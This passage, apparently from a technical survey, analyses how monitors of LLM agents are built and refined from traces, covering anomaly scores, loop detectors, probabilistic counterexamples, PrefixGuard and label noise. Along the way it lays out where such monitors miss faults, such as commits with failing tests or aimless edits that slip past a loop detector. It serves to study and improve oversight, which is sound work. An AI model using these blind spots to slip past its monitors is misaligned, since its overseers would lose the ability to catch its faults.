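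The criterion works best when the agent already reacts to the danger. An agent that took more care with the live website would behave differently there, so the question would have a positive gain. If the agent overlooks the difference, the tree will not capture it. But a harmless habit, such as using different formatting tools for different programming languages, can have a high gain and take up several states.

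Koohestani and colleagues classify their abstraction as model-irrelevant, which in an MDP requires each action to have the same results in all merged states. The criterion does not ensure this. It merges the two deployment states, which violate the condition, because the agent chooses each action equally often in both. The tree in the prototype predicts the next action, but in their appendix they also allow it to predict whether a run later violates the property.

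### Alarms on unlikely runs

The prototype's anomaly detector multiplies the probabilities of the transitions in a run. To avoid very small numbers, it adds their logarithms:

ℓₖ = Σ log P(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), summed over the first k transitions.

This sum falls as a run gets longer, so the detector compares runs only at fixed checkpoints, such as after 10, 20 and 30 transitions. At checkpoint k, it uses all past runs of at least k transitions to calculate the mean μₖ and the standard deviation σₖ of their scores. It raises an alarm if

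ℓₖ < μₖ − zσₖ.

With z = 1.645, about 5% of normal runs would fall below the limit at any one checkpoint if the scores followed a normal distribution. A long run passes several checkpoints, so its overall chance of a false alarm is higher. It would be 40% for ten independent checks, but the actual figure would be lower because each score includes all the earlier transitions. If each round in runs A to D takes one edit and one test call, those runs have only eight transitions and end before the first checkpoint, so the detector could score them only afterwards.

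A more serious weakness is that the formula does not include the probability of the agent's choice of tool. Suppose that, in 1,000 past moments with failing tests, the agent committed its work only 10 times, and the commit command worked each time. Then

P(failing, commit, committed) = 10/10 = 1.

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a commit with failing tests does not lower the likelihood of a new run. Including the probability of the tool choice would multiply that likelihood by 0.01. The tree separates states by which tool the agent is likely to choose, but the alarm does not account for how unusual the choice was.

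The score can also make a stuck agent look more normal than a successful one. Take an abstraction that records only whether any test fails, and suppose that 70% of past test runs ended with a failure and 30% without one. If edits never change the abstract state, only the test results affect the score. With natural logarithms, the scores after four rounds are

- runs A and D, which fail three times and then pass: 3 log 0.7 + log 0.3 = −2.27;
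- runs B and C, which fail four times: 4 log 0.7 = −1.43.

The detector would give the stuck runs higher likelihood scores. An alarm on unusually high scores might catch some predictable loops, but Koohestani and colleagues set only a lower limit.

Transitions missing from the traces have the opposite effect. Their probability is zero, so a single one makes the whole run impossible under the model and triggers an alarm at the next checkpoint. Koohestani and colleagues deliberately omit smoothing so that the model contains only observed behaviour. The first commit with failing tests would therefore count as impossible, but one earlier example in the traces would make the next one look completely normal.

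### The test on file operations

Koohestani and colleagues tested the detector on traces of reading and writing files. They generated 1,000 baseline traces from random operations, varying the length and the ratio of reads to writes, and 1,000 anomalous traces. The detector found anomalies but also raised many false alarms related to the read/write ratio. Because the baseline operations were random, the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a language model's runs, where each action depends on the task and on earlier results.

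The likelihood formula may explain some of these false alarms. Suppose a read leaves the abstract state unchanged 95% of the time and a write does so 80% of the time, and each otherwise leads to a single other state. A read then adds −0.20 to the score on average, and a write adds −0.50 because its result is less predictable. A run with 10 reads and 10 writes would score about −7.0, and one with 2 reads and 18 writes would score about −9.4, so the second run would look less likely even if nothing was wrong.

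The planned remedy was refinement, which would split the abstract states behind such errors. Koohestani and colleagues had not implemented the refinement loop, which they describe as ongoing work, so the experiment tested only the initial tree. Refinement would also need predicates that make the results of writes more predictable. Separating reads from writes would not be enough, because the formula already uses separate probabilities for each tool.

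### Paths that no recorded run supports

The planned loop checks a property on the MDP. If the model checker finds a violating path, TriCEGAR searches its stored prefixes for a matching run. If it finds one, it reports a real violation. Otherwise, it treats the path as spurious and splits an abstract state along that path, again choosing the question with the highest information gain about the next action. The loop ends when the property holds, TriCEGAR finds a real violation, no split has enough information gain, or the tree reaches a size limit.

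The paper describes the test for a spurious path in two ways. In the main text, a path is spurious if it contains a step that no run has taken. But the MDP gives such steps a probability of zero, so its paths never contain them and this test would never find a spurious path. In the appendix, a path is spurious if no recorded run matches the whole path or could plausibly be extended to match it. A path can fail this test only by joining steps from different runs, or from different parts of one run.

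Take the rule that an agent must not send anything from a confidential folder, and suppose there are two recorded runs:

- confidential folder → file open → file closed;
- public folder → file open → message sent.

Both runs pass through the same abstract state, "file open". The model therefore contains the path

confidential folder → file open → message sent,

which breaks the rule although neither run did. The question "is the open file confidential?" has a gain of 1 bit, because the agent closed one file and sent the other. TriCEGAR would split the state, and the violating path would disappear.

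That would be a mistake if the agent can send confidential files. If it does so in 1% of runs, the chance that 50 recorded runs contain no example is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The original model gave this real danger a nonzero probability, but the refined model gives it a probability of zero. Classical CEGAR rejects a path only when a solver has proved it impossible. A path's absence from the log is much weaker evidence, because a language model may call any tool available to it.

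The deployment example has the opposite result. Suppose the recorded runs are

- test server selected → ready → test site changed;
- live server selected → ready → live site changed.

The model now contains a path on which the agent selects the test server and changes the live site. This is impossible if the deployment tool works correctly, so the counterexample is spurious. But the agent takes the same action, "deploy", in both runs, so the question that would separate them has no gain. TriCEGAR therefore cannot remove this path, although its planned refinement would remove the possible violation in the other example.

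Checking for a matching run also becomes less informative as paths get longer. If an agent has two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible paths, and 1,000 recorded runs cover at most 0.1% of them. Almost any long violating path would then have no matching run, whether or not the agent could follow it. Removing all such paths would leave only the recorded sequences, and the model would be little use for predicting new runs.

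The test is unnecessary for simple safety properties. If the property is "the agent never reaches a failure state" and the abstraction keeps failures separate from other states, the model contains a failure only if a recorded run reached one, and that run is a real counterexample. The test can make a difference only for properties that depend on the order of steps, as in the two examples, or on probabilities.

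Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that their test is meant to identify states worth splitting and gives no guarantee for unobserved behaviour. When a property holds on the model, they conclude only that all recorded runs satisfy it. If the property is a rule about individual runs, a developer could establish the same thing by checking the recordings directly.

Later work on agents finds abstractions in other ways. *ATLAS* (2026) combines automata learning with an abstraction guided by a language model to discover agents' strategies. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) revises the state that an agent uses for its own decisions, not a monitor's state. A language model examines failed runs to find information that the state lacked and successful runs to find information that it could drop. The model is instructed not to recommend copying a reference run's sequence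 of actions. Revising the state this way would favour information that affects success, even if it does not help predict the next action.

### Counterexamples with too much probability

A single path is usually not enough to show that a probability is too high. For example, a system may exceed a 20% limit on the risk of failure through hundreds of paths, each with a probability below 1%. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) therefore defines a probabilistic counterexample as a set of finite paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit. Ordinary model checking does not produce this set, so a monitor needs an additional algorithm to find it.

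TriCEGAR describes a plan to build on the method in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009), which turns the search into a shortest-path problem. If each transition with probability P has length −log P, adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path to failure is the most likely one. The algorithm can then add the next most likely paths until the total probability exceeds the limit.

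In 2008, Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, combined this idea with predicate abstraction. Their method works as follows:

1. Calculate the highest probability of failure in the abstract model. If it is within the limit, the real system is safe.
2. Otherwise, take the most likely failing paths one at a time and have a solver check whether the program can follow them.
3. If the possible paths together exceed the limit, report a real violation.
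4. If they would not exceed it even with all the unchecked probability added, the counterexample is spurious. Derive a new predicate from an impossible path and start again.
5. If neither is true, check more paths or refine the model, depending on how many impossible paths the user allows.

In one example, the failure probability may be at most 30%, but the first abstract model gives 100%. The most likely path accounts for 81% and is impossible. That leaves at most 19%, which is below the limit, so the counterexample is spurious. Interpolation produces one new predicate, and the next model is precise enough to prove the property.

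The probabilities of the possible paths can't always be added together, because the paths may begin in different concrete states. If one path has a probability of 15% and requires a variable to start at 0, and another has a probability of 10% and requires it to start at 1, no starting state allows both. The risk is then 15% or 10%, depending on the starting value, rather than 25%. Hermanns and colleagues use a solver to find the starting state with the largest total probability.

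Their tool was most useful for large models. For one version of a wireless network protocol, it took 306 seconds, compared with 2,024 for a conventional checker. For another version, it finished in 311 seconds, while the conventional checker timed out after two hours. It was slower than the conventional checker on some small models, where there was little to gain from abstraction.

Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) showed in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* that for some more complex properties, neither a set of paths nor a Markov chain is enough as a counterexample, and a smaller MDP may be needed. Finding the smallest such MDP is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm can find one from which nothing more can be removed. Hermanns and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only whether the probability of reaching a bad state exceeds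 a limit.

### Bounds from a game

In *Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Software*, Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoid listing paths by calculating lower and upper bounds on the probability. They treat the abstract model as a two-player game. In each abstract state, one player chooses which of its concrete states the system is in, and the other makes any choices that the system leaves open. For the maximum probability of failure, the second player always tries to cause a failure. The game gives the lower bound if the first player tries to prevent the failure and the upper bound if the first player helps cause it. The gap between the bounds measures the uncertainty that the abstraction adds.

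Their example is a program that sends up to two messages and stops after the first failure. Each message fails with a probability of 0.1, so the highest possible risk is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The initial abstraction records whether a message has failed and whether any messages are left. It does not distinguish one remaining message from two, so the model allows the program to keep sending forever, and the bounds on this risk are 0.1 and 1. Adding the predicate "is exactly one message left?" raises the lower bound to 0.19, and a further refinement lowers the upper bound to the same value.

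The method splits states where the first player's choice changes the bound, so it targets states that combine different risks. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) reports tests of a related version that reduced a network protocol from about 2.1 million states to 855, with upper and lower bounds that still differed by less than 0.01%.

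Applying this method to agent traces would require more than replacing the information-gain formula. Hermanns, Kattenbelt and their colleagues start from programs or models that specify the possible results of each step and their probabilities. A trace contains only one result for each concrete state, and that state almost never recurs. Suppose an abstract state groups 100 recorded states, of which 99 led to success and one to a violation. If the first player can choose any of them and each always has its recorded result, the bounds are 0 and 1. For useful bounds, the monitor would first have to combine similar states into smaller groups with enough visits to estimate their risks. It would then need a separate check that the states in each group have similar risks.

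## Refining a monitor from its false alarms and misses

TriCEGAR's planned refinement starts from violating paths in a model. A developer can instead start from a monitor's mistakes on actual runs. Unlike a spurious counterexample, a false alarm comes from a run that took place, so the developer only has to check whether the full record of the run shows a fault.

If the record of an apparent false alarm shows a fault, the alarm was correct and the run's label needs changing. If it shows none, the developer looks for a detail that distinguishes this run from faulty ones and adds it to the abstraction. Sometimes the record contains no such detail, as with the AgentDojo bank transfers whose approvals nobody had logged, and the software has to log more.

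### Finding the mistakes

A miss is harder to find than a false alarm because the monitor didn't flag the run. The developer has to learn of it from an outcome label, a user's complaint or a review of runs without alarms. If 1% of those runs contain a fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty run.

False alarms can also stay hidden if the operator stops the agent at every alarm. In run D, we can tell that the alarm in round 2 is false only because the agent continues and passes the tests in round 4. To measure false alarms, the operator has to let some runs continue after an alarm, in a sandbox if the next action could do harm.

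### A procedure for choosing new predicates

With enough labelled runs, a developer could refine a monitor as follows:

1. Group the runs that have the same abstract trace up to the point where the monitor should decide.
2. In each group that contains both harmless and faulty runs, pair every harmless run with every faulty one.
3. List candidate predicates and record which pairs each one separates by giving different answers. If two runs agree on every logged variable, no predicate can separate them, so log more.
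4. Choose as few predicates as possible that together separate all the remaining pairs.
5. Test the new abstraction on runs that played no part in steps 1 to 4.
6. Merge any new states whose separation changes no verdict.

Step 4 is a set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. A greedy method repeatedly picks the predicate that separates the most remaining pairs. With 100 pairs, it never uses more than about five times the minimum number of predicates, and it usually gets much closer to the minimum.

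Step 6 gives each state more data. But in a risk predictor, merging states that have the same verdict but different risks can distort other forecasts, so the developer should recalculate the risks after each merge.

Compiler researchers have automated a similar search. *Precondition Inference for Peephole Optimizations in LLVM* (2016) describes a tool, Alive-Infer, that works out when a compiler can safely replace one short piece of code with another. It looks for groups of examples that match on every current predicate but include both safe and unsafe cases, then searches for a new predicate that separates safe from unsafe in a sample of these examples. It treats any groups that remain mixed as unsafe. Alive-Infer can use a solver to generate more examples, whereas a developer of an agent monitor has to wait for more runs or pay for them.

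*Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) applies the set-cover idea to whole traces. Its algorithm combines simple statements about the order of events until one formula is true of all the positive traces and none of the negative ones. A greedy search was faster than decision trees and produced smaller formulas, but it may stop without finding a separating formula, while decision trees always find one eventually.

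### A better signature for the four runs

A loop detector needs a slightly different procedure because its alarms come from matches within a single run. The new signature has to distinguish the steps that matched in each harmless run but leave at least one match in each stuck run.

If the state pairs the number of failing tests with the number of different files edited so far, the monitor no longer raises a false alarm on D. The first three states in D become (5, 1), (5, 2) and (5, 3), so none repeats. In B and C, the agent edits only one file, so (5, 1) still repeats in round 2. Run A never repeats a state because its number of failing tests falls every round.

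Two further runs defeat this signature:

- **Run E** is slow but useful work. The agent rewrites one file in four stages, and the tests fail 5, 5, 5 and 0 times. The state (5, 1) repeats in round 2 and causes a false alarm.
- **Run F** is aimless. The agent edits a different file each round, none of which the failing tests use, and five tests fail every time. The number of files keeps rising, so the detector misses the fault.

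After three rounds, E has the same abstract trace as C, and F has the same as D. No rule based only on these two numbers can classify all four runs correctly at that point.

Splitting states further only removes repeat alarms, so it cannot correct the miss on F. Dropping the file count would catch F but bring back the false alarm on D, so the detector needs a different variable.

The table shows the set-cover procedure applied to the five runs that still have five failing tests after round 3. Six pairs need separating, since each of the stuck runs B, C and F has to differ from both D and E. The second question ignores comments and layout, so cosmetic edits don't count as changes to the code.

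| Question after round 3 | B | C | F | D | E | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the agent edited more than one file? | no | no | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Does the code differ from the code after every earlier round? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Has the agent edited a file that the failing tests use? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 2 |

The greedy method picks the question about the code, which separates every pair except F–D and F–E. The question about the failing tests separates both of those, so the file count is unnecessary.

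A loop detector can combine the two chosen questions in one signature consisting of the number of failing tests and the contents, excluding comments and layout, of the files those tests use. The next table shows the round of the first alarm, assuming every edit in B to E is to a file the failing tests use.

| Signature | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
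| Failing tests and number of files edited | none | 2 | 2 | none | 2 | none |
| Failing tests and the code they use | none | 3 | 2 | none | none | 2 |

The last signature gives the right verdict on all six runs, though it catches B a round later and requires the software to log which files each test uses. An agent that made aimless changes to the relevant code would still go undetected, and that miss would lead to another refinement.

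### States based on outcomes

Cho and colleagues tested two other ways to use outcomes when choosing an agent monitor's states, both with their last-activity automaton. In the discriminative version, they compared which activities followed each state in successful and failed runs. Features based on these differences raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.15 on five of nine datasets and changed it by less than 0.01 on the other four. The baseline used only the length of each run and how varied its activities were, so the test doesn't show that these features are better than those of the ordinary automaton.

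The other version uses an information bottleneck, which groups activities A into clusters C by minimising

I(C; A) − β I(C; Y),

where Y is the outcome. The first term measures how much the clusters reveal about the exact activity, and I(C; Y) measures how much they reveal about success or failure. A higher β favours keeping distinctions that help predict the outcome. Cho and colleagues then grouped the clusters again to form broader phases.

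This method raised the average AUROC across eight datasets to 0.722, which is 0.044 higher than with activity counts alone. The gain was 0.143 on the safety benchmark ATBench but nearly zero on SWE-agent and OSWorld. The reported results use the best number of clusters and β for each dataset, so some of the gain may come from the choice of settings.

The information bottleneck can only regroup existing activities, so it cannot supply a missing predicate, such as one that separates two kinds of commit that share a symbol. Cho and colleagues prove that a cluster never contains more information about the outcome than the activities in it, though clusters can make a pattern easier to learn.

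### PrefixGuard

PrefixGuard starts from more detailed records that include each step's tool, arguments, result and status. Huang and colleagues train a neural network on these records to predict whether a run will fail within a chosen number of steps. The network also learns to sort steps into 16 or 32 event categories meant to help predict failure, so steps that use different tools can share a category.

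The researchers then build an automaton by merging histories that have similar failure risks and would still have similar risks after the same next event. Across four benchmarks and several time horizons, the automata averaged between 5 and 32 states. They kept about 91% of the network's average precision, a measure of how well a monitor ranks moments that precede a failure above other moments.

That percentage is inflated when failures are common, because even random scores then have a high average precision. For predicting eventual failure on WebArena, random scores would reach about 0.80, compared with 0.92 for the automaton and 0.95 for the network. The automaton therefore kept 97% of the network's score but only about 78% of the network's lead over random scores.

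One of their experiments comes close to the splitting step in the procedure above. On tau2-bench, the automaton gave all unfinished runs in one state the same 13.8% risk of failing within three steps. Huang and colleagues added a rule that the agent must read something between any two writes, which split the state into three:

| Status of the rule | Recorded visits | Risk of failure within three steps |
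|---|---|---|
| Not broken, and no write awaiting a read | 283 | 9.8% |
| Not broken, but no read since the last write | 53 | 15.8% |
| Broken | 69 | 30.8% |

Tracking this rule throughout the automaton raised average precision from 0.457 to 0.510. On TerminalBench, a rule against two consecutive format warnings raised average precision only from 0.179 to 0.181.

The tau2-bench rule was also less precise than it sounds, because it used the learned event categories instead of the tool calls. In one run, rebooting a phone and checking whether it could send picture messages both counted as writes. Two real changes to the phone's settings, made between those two steps, counted as neither reads nor writes. The rule still helped predict failure, but a developer could not rely on it to show that a particular agent had broken the rule.

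### Which steps have been tested on agents

These experiments cover parts of the procedure, but none tests the whole cycle on an agent.

| Step | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|
| Use outcome labels to find faulty runs | Tested on several benchmarks |
| Split a mixed state with a new predicate | Tested with hand-written rules on two benchmarks, with a clear gain on one |
| Choose the predicate automatically from false alarms and misses | Not tested in these studies |
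| Check the result on held-out runs | Tested, mostly on familiar tasks and agents |
| Merge states with similar risks | Tested in PrefixGuard |
| Repeat the cycle while the agent is in use | Not tested in these studies |

### Learning from human feedback

Researchers have tested a repeated cycle of feedback and adjustment on image classifiers. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, describe a monitor that warns when an image probably belongs to a class the classifier has never learned. It builds on the fixed regions of *Outside the Box* but measures how far an image is from the known examples. If a cluster of known examples has centre c and extends a distance rᵢ from it in dimension i, the distance to a new point p is

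maxᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ.

The monitor measures the point's distance to the nearest cluster of the predicted class and warns if that distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 1, and a distance of 1 means the point is on the edge of the box around the cluster.

A person then labels each flagged image. If a warning was false and fewer than 90% of all warnings have been correct, the monitor moves its cluster centres to fit the new data and raises the threshold. The increase depends on how many labelled images of that class the monitor already has. For example, suppose an image at distance 1.4 causes a false alarm when the threshold is 1, and the monitor has twice as many examples as it needs to learn a class. The threshold then rises by half the difference, to 1.2. If a warning was correct, the system stores the image and retrains the classifier once it has enough examples of the new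 class.

Lukina and colleagues tested the monitor on five image datasets, with about half of the classes unknown at the start. On handwritten digits, 81% of its warnings were correct, compared with 60% for the fixed-region monitor. It also did better on three other datasets but slightly worse on traffic signs (67% against 70%).

This feedback reduces false alarms but doesn't reveal misses, because nobody labels the images that the monitor accepts. On a dataset of letters and digits, the adaptive monitor led the system to learn at most 42 of the 47 classes, while the fixed-region monitor led it to learn all 47. The adaptive monitor gave fewer warnings, which may have left the system fewer chances to discover new classes. An agent monitor would have the same problem unless somebody also reviewed runs that raised no warnings. Labelling would also take much longer, because reviewers would have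 to judge long traces instead of naming images.

### Asking what the agent would have done

The logs of a run are sometimes not enough to judge it. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua et al., 2023) describes a method modelled on CEGAR in which a human investigator asks what a program would have done in different circumstances. The investigator changes some of the logged values, and a solver uses the program's code to work out how it would have acted. The investigator then uses the answer to choose the next question.

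In their example, a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a turn. The other car goes straight on, and they crash. The log fits a reasonable driver, a reckless one or one that was trying to cause a crash. Two questions distinguish them:

| | Could a different signal have made the car wait? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling? |
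|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | yes | no |
| Reckless | no | no |
| Trying to crash | no | yes |

The answers are reliable because the solver considers everything the code could do under the stated conditions. A language model's behaviour is far harder to analyse this way, but a developer can restart an agent from a saved moment, change one detail and sample its next action many times. Chen and colleagues used this method to study repeated calls. Restarting agents could also help label runs. If 20 copies of an agent continue from round 3 of run D and 18 pass the tests, an alarm at that point was probably false. The copies show only what is likely, and each one takes as much computation as continuing the original run.

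### Scarce and incorrect labels

Refinement needs labelled runs, and faults may be rare. If 1% of runs are faulty, a developer has to examine about 2,000 to find 20 faults. Cho and colleagues suggest that as few as 16 to 160 labelled traces may be enough for failure prediction, because 10% of the training data gave 95% of the final AUROC on three of four datasets. But chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a predictor that falls from 0.70 to 95% of that value (0.665) loses more than a sixth of its advantage over chance. The four datasets also contained many failures, so the estimate does not apply to rare faults.

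Outcome labels can also be wrong for the monitor's purpose. Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs against five rules, such as sending refunds only to an allowed payment method. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. The researchers confirmed each violation in the original trace, because their automaton could join parts of different runs into a path that no agent had followed.

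In one task, a customer wanted to return some items and exchange a pair of boots from the same order, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. One agent made the return first, which blocked the exchange. Another made the exchange first and then attempted a return that the system rejected. Both attempted an action that the order's status no longer allowed, but only the first failed the task. A monitor for rule violations should raise an alarm on both, while a monitor for task failure should raise one only on the first.

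Reviewing runs individually helps but is not always conclusive. AI reviewers examined 500 failed runs for Huang and colleagues and could not assess 147 of them from the available evidence. On SkillsBench, they could not assess 87 out of 125.

Incorrect labels are particularly harmful if the procedure must separate every faulty run from every harmless one. Suppose a group contains 100 harmless runs, but two are mislabeled "faulty". This creates 2 × 98 = 196 pairs with no real difference, and the procedure may add meaningless predicates to separate them. A developer can reduce this risk by reviewing the labels in mixed groups and accepting a predicate only if it separates several independent faulty runs from harmless ones.

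### Overfitting

Even with correct labels, a predicate may separate the known runs by coincidence. With five harmless and five faulty runs, a predicate whose answers are as random as coin tosses has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If the developer tries 1,000 such predicates, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%.

Combining predicates makes this worse. *On Scaling Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference* (2019), which learns conditions that hold throughout a program's loops, notes that a sufficiently flexible class of formulas can trivially fit any set of examples. It therefore allows only small formulas. The same reasoning favours choosing the fewest predicates in step 4, but a single predicate can still fit by coincidence if there are enough candidates.

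Testing on held-out runs exposes most of these coincidences. But if the developer uses the same held-out runs to choose among many refinements, the final abstraction may fit those runs by chance too. Each round of refinement therefore needs some fresh runs. These should include faulty runs, because a developer can always reduce a loop detector's false alarms by splitting states until the detector rarely raises an alarm.

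### Changes to the agent

A refinement may stop working when the developer changes the agent's model, tools or tasks. Dubey's monitor, for example, needed recalibration after the model changed. Huang and colleagues have not measured how well PrefixGuard works on unseen tasks or agents.

A pattern can reverse between types of task. On SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues counted an average of 54.8 returns to earlier states in failed runs and 25.3 in successful ones. On WebArena, failed runs averaged 6.4 returns and successful ones 9.9. A loop threshold learned from coding runs would therefore tend to flag successful web runs more often than failed ones.

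Developers can keep the tasks that caused false alarms and misses, and recheck the monitor by running each updated agent on them. Replaying the old traces is not enough, because the new agent may behave differently. Predicates about the task, such as whether the tests have passed, will probably stay more reliable after an update than predicates based on a particular model's wording. Developers still need new data to re-estimate any learned probabilities.

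### When to tune the threshold instead

Changing a threshold takes much less work than collecting pairs and searching for predicates, so it makes sense to try it first. It can help if the monitor already scores most faulty runs higher than harmless ones. The result still needs checking on new runs. Huang and colleagues set PrefixGuard's thresholds to limit false alarms to 10%, but on tau2-bench the actual rate averaged between 11% and 13%.

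To estimate how many errors tuning could remove, a developer can group labelled runs that have identical abstract traces. The fewest errors possible in each group is the number of runs with the less common label. Suppose a monitor makes 60 errors on 1,000 runs, and these minimums add up to 20. Better thresholds or rules could remove at most 40 errors, and removing the other 20 would require a finer abstraction or a richer record.

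This estimate is useful only if most groups contain several runs. If every run has its own abstract trace, the minimum is zero only because a rule could memorise each label. The abstraction is then too fine for the available data, and the developer should merge states before looking for new predicates.
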